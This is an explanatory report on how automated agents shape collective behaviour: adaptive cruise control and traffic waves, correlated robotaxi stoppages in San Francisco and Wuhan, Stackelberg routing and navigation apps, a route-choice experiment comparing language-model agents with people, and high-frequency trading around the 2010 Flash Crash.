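If human drivers damp disturbances slightly, a small share of amplifying cars can cancel their effect. Suppose that each person passes on 0.98 of a disturbance and each ACC car passes on 1.23 times what it receives. Because gains multiply, disturbances grow overall once the ACC share exceeds

−ln 0.98 ÷ (ln 1.23 − ln 0.98) ≈ 9%.

One ACC car therefore cancels the damping of about ten human drivers. The ACC car's gain of 1.23 comes from a road test, but the human gain of 0.98 is an assumption. The result depends heavily on that assumption, so the table gives the tipping share for several human gains. Its last column uses a gain of 1.045, the largest that the 2015 electric car's model produced at its longest gap.

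| Assumed human gain | Tipping share, ACC gain 1.23 | Tipping share, ACC gain 1.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 54% |
| 0.98 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 18% |
| Above 1 | Already unstable | Already unstable |

The bottom row covers the earlier worked example, in which people had a gain of 1.02. Such traffic has no tipping point, but ACC cars can still make it worse. Replacing nine of 100 human drivers with ACC cars that have a gain of 1.23 raises the growth of a disturbance from about 7-fold to about 39-fold. An ACC with a gain of 1.01 would improve the same traffic despite being string unstable. Both papers caution that their results do not establish whether ACC is better or worse than the people it replaces.

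The share in the table is the share of cars with ACC switched on, which is smaller than the share that have it. By mid-2018, manufacturers offered ACC on 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States, but many owners leave it off. Four of the seven tested models cannot use it below 25 mph, so people drive those cars themselves in slow, dense traffic. Like the earlier example, the calculation assumes a single rhythm, and it has not been tested on the road. Gunter and colleagues measured how ACC cars affect one another, but their platoon had no ordinary drivers among the followers, so it does not show how a few ACC cars affect everyone else.

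### Do people damp waves or create them?

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that human drivers absorb disturbances better than commercial ACC does. Their main evidence is an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file along a straight road in Hefei, China. In the run shown in the paper, the lead car averaged 39 km/h, and small variations in speed faded without forming a wave.

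There is no equally large record of ACC cars in ordinary driving, so the researchers simulated one. They kept the recorded speeds of the human-driven lead car and replaced the 24 cars behind it with copies of a model based on Gunter and colleagues' measurements. Six bands of slow traffic formed and grew as they moved backwards. Across four scenarios, the simulated ACC cars used 2.7 to 5.0 times as much fuel as the human-driven cars, at almost the same average speeds.

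This result agrees in direction with the road test of seven sedans, but the fuel figures are not a good guide to real traffic. The simulated cars' accelerations had a root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to large values) of 3.2 to 8.5 metres per second squared. The top of that range is close to continuous emergency braking, which no real line of cars could keep up. The simulation limited commanded acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go traffic. They also say that the fuel figures come from one calibrated system and are not predictions for ACC in general. Every follower in the simulation was automated, so the result does not show what a small share of automated cars would do.

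Zhou and colleagues attribute the human advantage to how people vary their gaps. In a separate experiment, 11 drivers followed a car through the same speed changes in a total of 109 runs. They usually kept a habitual time gap but sometimes left a much longer one, and above roughly 24 km/h these longer gaps grew faster than speed did. A driver with spare room can absorb a slowdown without braking hard. By contrast, 22 production ACC systems kept a nearly constant time gap at all speeds.

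The paper also attributes the instability to uniformity, because identical cars react identically and their errors line up. One version of this is plausible. If 20 identical cars each enlarge one rhythm by 15%, it grows about 16-fold, but it grows only about fourfold if ten of them are a different model that leaves that rhythm unchanged. However, the simulation gave every ACC car the same settings, so its results don't show how much of the harm came from uniformity and how much from a bad rule. A varied fleet would still amplify disturbances if every model had a gain above 1.

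The Hefei result appears to conflict with the circular-track experiments and with an experiment on a line of 51 human-driven cars. Gunter and colleagues note in their earlier paper that jams emerged in that line from driving behaviour alone. Rui Jiang, who led the 51-car experiment, is also an author of the Hefei paper.

Speed explains at most some of the difference. Traffic with waves on Stern and colleagues' circular track averaged about 21 to 23 km/h, just below the speed at which Zhou and colleagues found that gaps become more generous. But the calmest of Zhou and colleagues' four human scenarios averaged only 28 km/h, while a much rougher one averaged 45 km/h. They describe the scenarios as ranging from smooth motion to "strongly amplified oscillation", so even in Hefei people did not damp disturbances in every run.

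Density probably matters more. The circle had about 12 metres of road per car, including the car itself. Its length was fixed, so a driver who opened a gap took that space from somebody else. A line of cars on an open road can stretch, giving everyone more room. Stern and colleagues' instruction to close gaps also discouraged the long gaps that Zhou and colleagues think absorb disturbances.

The line may also have been too short to reveal some instability. A human gain of 1.02 would enlarge a disturbance only 1.6 times over 24 followers, which is easy to miss among ordinary variations in speed. Over 50 followers it would grow 2.7 times, and on a circle the same disturbance comes round again on every lap. The experiments are therefore compatible if people's gain is slightly below 1 when they have room and slightly above 1 when they are crowded or hurrying. An assumed gain of 0.98 is then reasonable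 only when they have room.

### Why a fleet can stop all at once

Suppose a company runs 800 robotaxis and each needs help from a remote worker 1% of the time. If their problems are unrelated, about eight cars need help at any moment, and almost never more than 20, so a small team can cope. If a single cause affects all 800 cars together 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but the team gets either no requests or 800, and data from ordinary days would give little warning of the surge.

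Something like this happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Republic World (2025) reported that Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

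Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer. During one power cut, this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could therefore usually handle a single junction, and the delays came from the shared queue for human help.

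The 829 cars were recorded as needing outside help in 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of about two stops per car. In over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with vehicles when it describes the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

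### What the stoppage did to other traffic

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest account of the effect on other people. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire.

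Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had the same weakness as the confirmation service, since everybody needed it at once. Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing a street could therefore require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

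These records do not show how much congestion the robotaxis caused. The power cut would have slowed traffic without them, and SFMTA says the two effects are hard to separate. The count of 42 could overstate Waymo's effect, because a blackout produces more blocked junctions and more calls of every kind. It could also be too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The individual cases are stronger evidence because they identify a car that stood in front of an ambulance. Without figures for total delay and the robotaxis' share of traffic, nobody can calculate how large their effect was relative to that share.

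Waymo said that its confirmation rules dated from early deployment and that it was adapting them to the fleet's current size. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and work with the emergency services.

Cars that run the same software share its faults, although the company can correct every car at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. All of the recalled vehicles had the flaw, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

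### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

The closest parallel to San Francisco came on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, when cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

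Police suspected a system failure and said that nobody was hurt. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports serious congestion and several rear-end collisions. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule telling them to stop where they were. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes, although the service had restarted in some outer districts after four months.

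The Wuhan incident is in one respect clearer evidence than the San Francisco one that a fleet can disrupt other traffic, because no report mentions a power cut or other emergency that was already slowing human drivers. Stopping may be sensible for one car that has lost its connection, since it keeps the car from driving into something. But when a hundred cars follow the same rule at once on major roads, they endanger everyone behind them.

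On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. The failures were correlated because the cars had been in the same jam for the same long time, not because they shared a software fault. There was also feedback, since each car that lost power made the jam worse for the others.

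## When other drivers cancel the effect of rerouted cars

Automated cars also affect traffic through the roads they take. If a delivery company moves its vans off a crowded bridge, traffic on the bridge speeds up, and drivers who had been avoiding it come back. Their return is an *offsetting response*, a change in other people's behaviour that cancels some or all of the agents' effect. Drivers can offset rerouting more easily than speed control, because they can choose their own route but can do little except follow a speed-controlled car when stuck behind it.

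### Selfish routes and a leader

Researchers usually model route choice as *selfish routing*, in which each driver takes the quickest route given what everyone else is doing. At equilibrium, all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. This is rarely the best outcome for the group, because drivers who join a busy road ignore the delay they add for everyone already on it.

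In *Stackelberg routing*, a leader controls a share of the cars and assigns their routes first. The other drivers then choose their own routes selfishly. The leader could be a robotaxi company, a city or a navigation app whose users follow its suggestions. Two small networks, each with two roads and a total traffic of 1, show how much the result can vary.

In the first network, one road is long but never congested, and always costs 1 in travel time. The other costs *x*, the fraction of traffic on it. Left alone, everyone takes the second road, since it never costs more than 1, and everyone ends up paying 1. If the leader sends a share *a* to the long road, the others stay where they are and pay 1 − *a*. The average cost is

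*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *a*) = 1 − *a* + *a*²

Controlling 10% of traffic therefore cuts the average travel time from 1 to 0.91. The rerouted drivers still take 1, while the others now take 0.9. The average falls to a minimum of 0.75 when *a* is one half, and sending more cars to the long road would raise it again. Leverage at 10% control is 0.9. The other drivers make the same choice as before and just arrive sooner, so strictly speaking this isn't steering.

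In the second network, the travel times on the two roads are *x* and *x* + 0.5. At equilibrium, 75% of drivers use the first road and 25% the second, and every trip takes 0.75. The best split would be 62.5% and 37.5%, with an average travel time of about 0.719. Suppose a leader controls 20% of traffic and sends all of it to the second road. If nobody else moved, that road would be slower than the first, so other drivers leave it until only 5% of all traffic is there by choice. This restores the 75 to 25 split, and every trip still takes 0.75.

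Each car that the leader adds to the second road displaces one free driver, who moves back to the road the leader was trying to relieve. This continues until the leader controls 25% of the cars, when no free drivers are left on the second road. Beyond that point, the average travel time falls as 1 − 1.5*a* + 2*a*², where *a* is the share of cars the leader controls, until *a* reaches 37.5%.

| Share controlled | Average cost, first network | Average cost, second network |
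|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.750 |
| 25% | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| 30% | 0.790 | 0.730 |
| 37.5% | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.719 |

The second network has a threshold because some drivers already use the road that the leader wants to fill. In the first network nobody does, so even one rerouted car helps. Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, proved a general version of this for any number of parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. The threshold is the equilibrium traffic on the emptiest of the roads that would carry more traffic in the best outcome. It is 0 in the first network and 0.25 in the second.

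Reaching the best possible outcome takes more control than making a first improvement. *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005) gives a method for calculating the smallest share of traffic that a leader must control to reach it. That share is 50% in the first network and 37.5% in the second. Controlling 37.5% of the traffic lowers the second network's average travel time by only 4.2%, a leverage of about 0.11. The rerouted drivers' travel time rises from 0.75 to 0.875, while everyone else's falls to 0.625.

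### What a leader can guarantee

The *price of anarchy* is the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to total travel time under the best possible routing. In the first network the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 4/3, and it is never higher in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. When travel times can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit, even in networks of parallel roads.

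The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden, in his work on Stackelberg scheduling, studied how far a leader can reduce this ratio. One of his strategies starts from the best overall traffic pattern and assigns the controlled cars to its slowest roads first, because selfish drivers won't choose those roads. According to the summary of his results in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010), this lowers the worst-case ratio on parallel roads to 4/(3 + *a*) when travel time rises linearly with traffic, and to 1/*a* for any relationship between the two, where *a* is the leader's share of traffic. A leader with 10% of traffic therefore lowers the linear limit only from 1.33 to 1.29. In the general case, the ratio has no limit without controlled cars, and 5% control still allows a total travel time up to 20 times the best possible.

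On more complicated networks, even that guarantee disappears. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed a family of networks in which the loss grows with the size of the network, whatever the leader does and whatever share of drivers it controls, short of 100%. In the version with many separate trips, the leader cannot control all the drivers on every trip, and the quickest route for those who remain free slows down other drivers. So without knowing the road layout, nobody can guarantee success from the controlled share alone. These networks are extreme cases built for a proof, though, and the result doesn't mean that rerouting fails in actual cities.

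They also found a way to route the controlled cars that keeps total travel time no higher than it would be if 1 + √(1 − *a*) times as much traffic were routed perfectly. That multiple is 2 with no controlled cars and 1.95 with 10% controlled, so controlling a small share again improves the guarantee very little.

### More road space and longer journeys

Automated cars might ease congestion on a road without leaving it if they can safely drive closer together, but other drivers can also respond to the freed space. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, studied networks in which every car, automated or not, takes its own quickest route. Adding automated cars never increases total delay if all cars share one origin and one destination and automation raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion, but without those conditions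 it can.

One of their examples has three places, A, B and C. Seventeen units of traffic go from A to B, 90 from B to C, and 20 from A to C, either directly or through B. The roads from A to B and from B to C each cost as much as the traffic on them, and the direct road costs 90 plus its traffic. At equilibrium, one unit of the A-to-C traffic goes through B. Now suppose that all the cars travelling from A to B are automated and need a quarter of the space. Their road gets faster, so 5.25 units of A-to-C traffic go through B and crowd the road that the 90 units depend on. Solving the equations gives these costs:

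| | No automated cars | All A-to-B cars automated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per driver, A to B | 18 | 9.5 |
| Cost per driver, B to C | 91 | 95.25 |
| Cost per driver, A to C | 109 | 104.75 |
| Total cost | 10,676 | 10,829 |

Automating 13% of the traffic raised total travel time by 1.4%, although it cut the automated cars' own travel time by nearly half. Mehr and Horowitz note that this could happen if a rich neighbourhood adopted automated cars first.

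Another of their examples is a form of *Braess's paradox*, in which extra road capacity attracts so many selfish drivers that the average journey gets longer. They report that making 10% of cars automated raises total delay from 504.3 to 518.6, or about 2.8%, but the road parameters printed with the example appear to give a rise of about 0.4%. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) adds that when ordinary and automated cars share the roads, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if delay rises linearly with traffic.

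### Navigation apps

Navigation apps influence far more journeys than automated cars do. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) puts Google Maps at over 2 billion monthly users. An app that gives each user the fastest available route makes the choice a well-informed selfish driver would make, so it is not a Stackelberg leader and should move traffic towards the selfish equilibrium. Its users probably also offset more of the effect of rerouted cars, because they learn within minutes that a road has become faster.

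*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) reports a simulation of Pasadena, California, in which app users left a congested freeway for nearby arterial roads until travel times on the alternatives were equal. About 17% of drivers were enough to equalize the times. The diversion could relieve the freeway, but it moved traffic onto streets with lights and stop signs, which handle heavy flows less efficiently.

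*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) simulates traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. When every car could change route during its journey, 7,000 kilometres of local roads received extra traffic in the morning peak. Three quarters of that length received fewer than six extra vehicles, so most residents would hardly have noticed, but 110 kilometres of local road became newly congested. Total delay was almost twice what it would have been at the selfish equilibrium, because cars reacting to current conditions overshoot. Both simulations support the complaint that apps send traffic through residential streets, but the second assumes universal use, so it doesn't show what a small share of rerouted cars would do.

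In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of cars that followed an app's route from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent imperfect knowledge. They tested six routing services and repeated each simulation ten times with different cars following the app.

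In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more cars followed an app. In Rome, the share of cars that minimised emissions ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's eco-routing, and the savings at those shares averaged 3.29%. With further adoption, emissions under four of the six services rose above their level with no app, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions at full adoption, by 19% to 22%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the apps in Rome added cars to main roads that were already busy, while those in Milan used main roads that had been fairly quiet.

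At full adoption, traffic used up to 14% fewer road segments than without the apps, and a larger share of emissions came from motorways and major roads. This is the reverse of the pattern in California, perhaps because the simulated Italian drivers used more back streets to begin with. As adoption rose, emissions under eco-routing changed in much the same way as under the other services, so choosing a lower-emission route for each car did not reliably reduce the city's total emissions.

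The harm at high adoption may be overstated because the app routes were based on typical traffic and did not adjust to the congestion that built up in the simulation. A live app would redirect some of its users. Google's own simulation found more favourable results. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) estimated that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. These averages include only app users and come from the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic.

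### A field test in ten cities

Google later tested deliberate rerouting on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. In each city the researchers chose about 100 congested road segments. On some days Google Maps ranked routes through those segments lower than it normally would, and directed drivers to alternatives that took a similar time. On other days it worked as usual. The researchers switched the whole city between the two settings so that they would not be comparing rerouted drivers with neighbours who benefited from the same rerouting.

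The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times.

Dividing 0.35% by 2% gives a leverage of at least 0.18. The chosen segments alone would give at least 1, but the effect should be largest there. The 0.18 figure is the better measure because it includes the roads that received the diverted cars, although it leaves out the rest of the city. The effect is small, but it reached drivers who don't use the app, and the alternative routes took about as long as the original ones.

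In the second worked network, a leader with 2% of traffic would have achieved nothing. Real drivers did not refill the relieved segments, perhaps because most did not know that anything had changed. Alternating the settings from day to day also gave commuters little chance to learn. If the rerouting became permanent, people could discover over several weeks that a familiar bottleneck had eased, and some of the gain might disappear. Researchers could test this by leaving the new setting on for months in some cities but not in others.

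### The same warning for people and language models

Whether other drivers offset the effect of rerouted cars also depends on what drivers expect one another to do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared people with agents run by language models, the software behind AI chatbots. Each simulated morning, every player chose one of two identical roads. The trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of players on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

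The first trials had no people in them, only 50 agents that all used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent knew the rules and its own last five journeys, and chose without communicating with the others. The researchers varied the daily traffic broadcast:

| Broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
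| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it and crowd that road | 95 |

With no broadcast, almost all the agents changed roads every day, so the congestion moved with them. About 96% of them stayed on one road when given the warning, because they expected other drivers to cancel out any gain from switching, which never happened. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds.

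People did much better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants, in 12 groups of 20, and paid them more for shorter journeys. Groups that saw the previous day's journey times and groups that saw the tip and warning both averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if each person had chosen a route by flipping a coin. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. Of 100 agents in groups of the same size, 98 followed the tip less than 10% of the time.

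Another 240 people then played in mixed groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | People's choices that followed the tip | People's average time (minutes) | Agents' average time (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

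People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, which offset most of the imbalance. With five agents, 25% of the group, the group did as well as an all-human one. Ten agents also made little difference to the average. Fifteen were too many to offset, because even if all five people took the other road, the split would be 15 to 5 and the average 70 minutes. This is the same limit as in the second worked network. Each road carries half the traffic at equilibrium, so free drivers can fully cancel the agents' choices only while agents make up no more than half of the group.

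People responded to the AI players without knowing how many there were. Their average estimates of the percentage of AI players were between 63% and 69%, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%. They may have just learned which road was faster, which was easy because the agents were so predictable. Real road networks offer more routes and less immediate feedback. The groups with more people also filled first, so the differences between groups may partly reflect when people joined.

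The agents' behaviour depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled permanently on one road. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning when it could reason before answering. But reasoning did not always prevent crowding. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the agents were also instructed to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance.

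Giving some agents different information from the others reduced the crowding without changing the model. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 71 minutes when all the agents saw yesterday's times and 95 minutes when they all received the tip and warning. It averaged 65 minutes when five received the tip and warning and the other 15 saw yesterday's times, because the five avoided the road that too many of the others were choosing.

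## How a few fast trading firms move market prices

Drivers can offset a rerouting scheme because they have time to notice a quicker road and switch to it. In financial markets, the fastest programs react within millionths of a second, so prices have already changed by the time most other traders act. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that high-frequency trading makes up roughly 55% of trading volume in US shares, and notes that neither of the main US market regulators has defined the term.

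### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The *best ask* is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, the *best bid* is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, and the *spread* is the gap between them. A *market maker* posts offers on both sides, hoping to buy at the bid, sell at the ask and keep the spread. These offers supply liquidity to other traders.

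The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that was at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash, is priced in steps, or *ticks*, of 0.25 index points, worth $12.50 per contract. Suppose traders are offering 500 contracts at each of the prices 1,150.00, 1,150.25 and 1,150.50. Someone who buys 700 at once takes all 500 at the lowest price and 200 at the next, so the lowest price on offer (the *best ask*) rises by one tick. If the sellers had halved each offer beforehand, the same purchase would have used up the contracts at the first two prices and raised the best ask by two ticks. Firms that post and cancel offers therefore affect how far other people's orders move the price, even when they do not trade.

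Kirilenko and colleagues found that about fifteen high-frequency accounts made a third of all E-mini trades in the three days before the crash. These accounts also supplied 34% of the standing offers that buyers accepted at the best ask. About 190 slower market makers supplied another 13%, and other kinds of trader supplied the rest, which was more than half.

On the day of the crash, the high-frequency accounts' share of volume fell to 28.57%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two thirds more contracts than usual. The fall in their share therefore doesn't show that they withdrew from the market.

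### Races to reach an out-of-date price

A firm with a standing offer can lose money when news makes its price wrong. Suppose a market maker in London is offering shares in a fund at £100.00 when a jump in Chicago futures makes them worth £100.05. The market maker tries to cancel while other firms try to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm wins even if they all saw the news at the same moment. If the market maker is one of six equally fast firms, it will cancel in time in only one race in six, on average. In the other five it loses 5p a share. Traders call buying at the outdated price *sniping* or *latency arbitrage*.

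A firm that can cancel quickly loses less to snipers, so it can afford to offer slightly better prices. When several offers have the same price, the E-mini market fills the earliest first, so a fast firm also gains by being the first to post an offer at a new price. Firms have paid for microwave links between cities and for space beside the exchange's computers to gain these advantages.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often such races happen. Ordinary order-book records show only the winner of a race because they leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel. The researchers obtained every message traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including those about failed attempts.

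Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the exchange's computers processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly later. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races showed a loss after one second.

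Six firms won 82% of the races. They accepted 80% of the offers traded in races but had posted only 42% of them, so on balance they were profiting from slower participants. Market makers recover such losses by widening the spread, so investors pay for the races even if they never take part in one. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.5 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%.

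The same researchers estimate that these small costs add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated from one exchange in one season, so the figure is much less certain than the London result. It also measures the harm from one practice, not the net effect of fast trading. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic markets made trading cheaper overall, although most of the decline in costs came before the mid-2000s.

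### Faster prices, and who trades in a fall

The main benefit that economists attribute to fast trading is quicker *price discovery*, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. The firms tended to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. The benefit came from orders that accepted other traders' offers, while the firms' own standing offers tended to lose out to better-informed traders.

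Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in the E-mini. Over the three days before the crash, high-frequency accounts made 34% of all purchases at the best ask, but 58% of the last 100 before that price rose and only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. In the second after they bought, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, or about $2 on a contract worth about $50,000.

These trades bring the price to its new level sooner, and they also take money from traders who were slow to cancel outdated orders. The same trade can therefore count as both price discovery and sniping. An investor who plans to hold shares for ten years gains little if their price is corrected a thousandth of a second earlier. Buying before a price rises is only weak evidence that a firm caused the rise, since a firm that merely predicted it would also buy.

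Fast firms' behaviour matters more to other investors when prices fall sharply. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) found in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* that, on average, fast firms bought when slower traders were selling heavily. They did this only when a single share was moving. When several shares had extreme movements at once, the fast firms took more liquidity than they supplied. A market maker that buys one falling share can protect itself by selling similar ones, which is probably much harder when they are all falling.

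Even the result for single shares may depend on the time scale. The extreme movements in that study lasted ten seconds. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined movements lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010, and found that high-frequency traders made the falls significantly worse, while slower traders contributed to the recovery. A high-frequency firm could sell in the first second and buy back over the next nine. A study using longer intervals would then record the firm as stabilising and miss that it had first made the fall worse.

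### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The standard account of the Flash Crash comes from a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Share prices had been falling all day and liquidity was thin. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect the shares it already owned against a further fall in prices. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

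Traders often link their sales to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more of them. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to own them. If volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 900 to 1,800, even though its owner is no more eager to sell. Those extra sales add to volume, which raises the program's sales again in the next minute. Marron (2010) identified this loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* on the day the official report came out.

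The strength of the loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of total volume within the next minute, counting the sale itself and each time other traders pass the contract on. The program then sells another 0.09*k* contracts in response. When *k* is 5.5, that is about half a contract, and the program ends up selling roughly twice as much per minute as it would without the feedback. When *k* exceeds about 11, each round of sales is larger than the last. The arithmetic is the same as for the social multiplier, but computers can complete many rounds in a few minutes. Nobody has measured *k* for that afternoon, and much of the volume had other causes.

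The program sold 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, around five times as fast as it would have on a normal day. Trading records show that over the previous three days, traders exchanged an average of about 99 E-mini contracts a second, or 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the program's 9% target would have meant selling about 530 contracts a minute, and selling all 75,000 would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. According to the official report, the same company had sold a similar quantity earlier in the year using a method that also depended on price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

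At first, high-frequency firms and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some were *arbitrageurs*, who bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. But market makers aim to hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the sixteen high-frequency accounts active that week never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the market makers could hold only a small fraction of the difference.

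Shortly before the market reached its lowest point, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. They also traded rapidly with one another. According to the official report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These trades greatly increased the volume that set the program's pace but absorbed almost none of the selling.

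Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing, and by 2:45:28 pm offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number available that morning. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, and by 3:08 pm it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

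The recovery is good evidence that the sales alone did not cause the collapse. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51 pm, while the price was rising. It was selling even faster than before, but buyers had returned.

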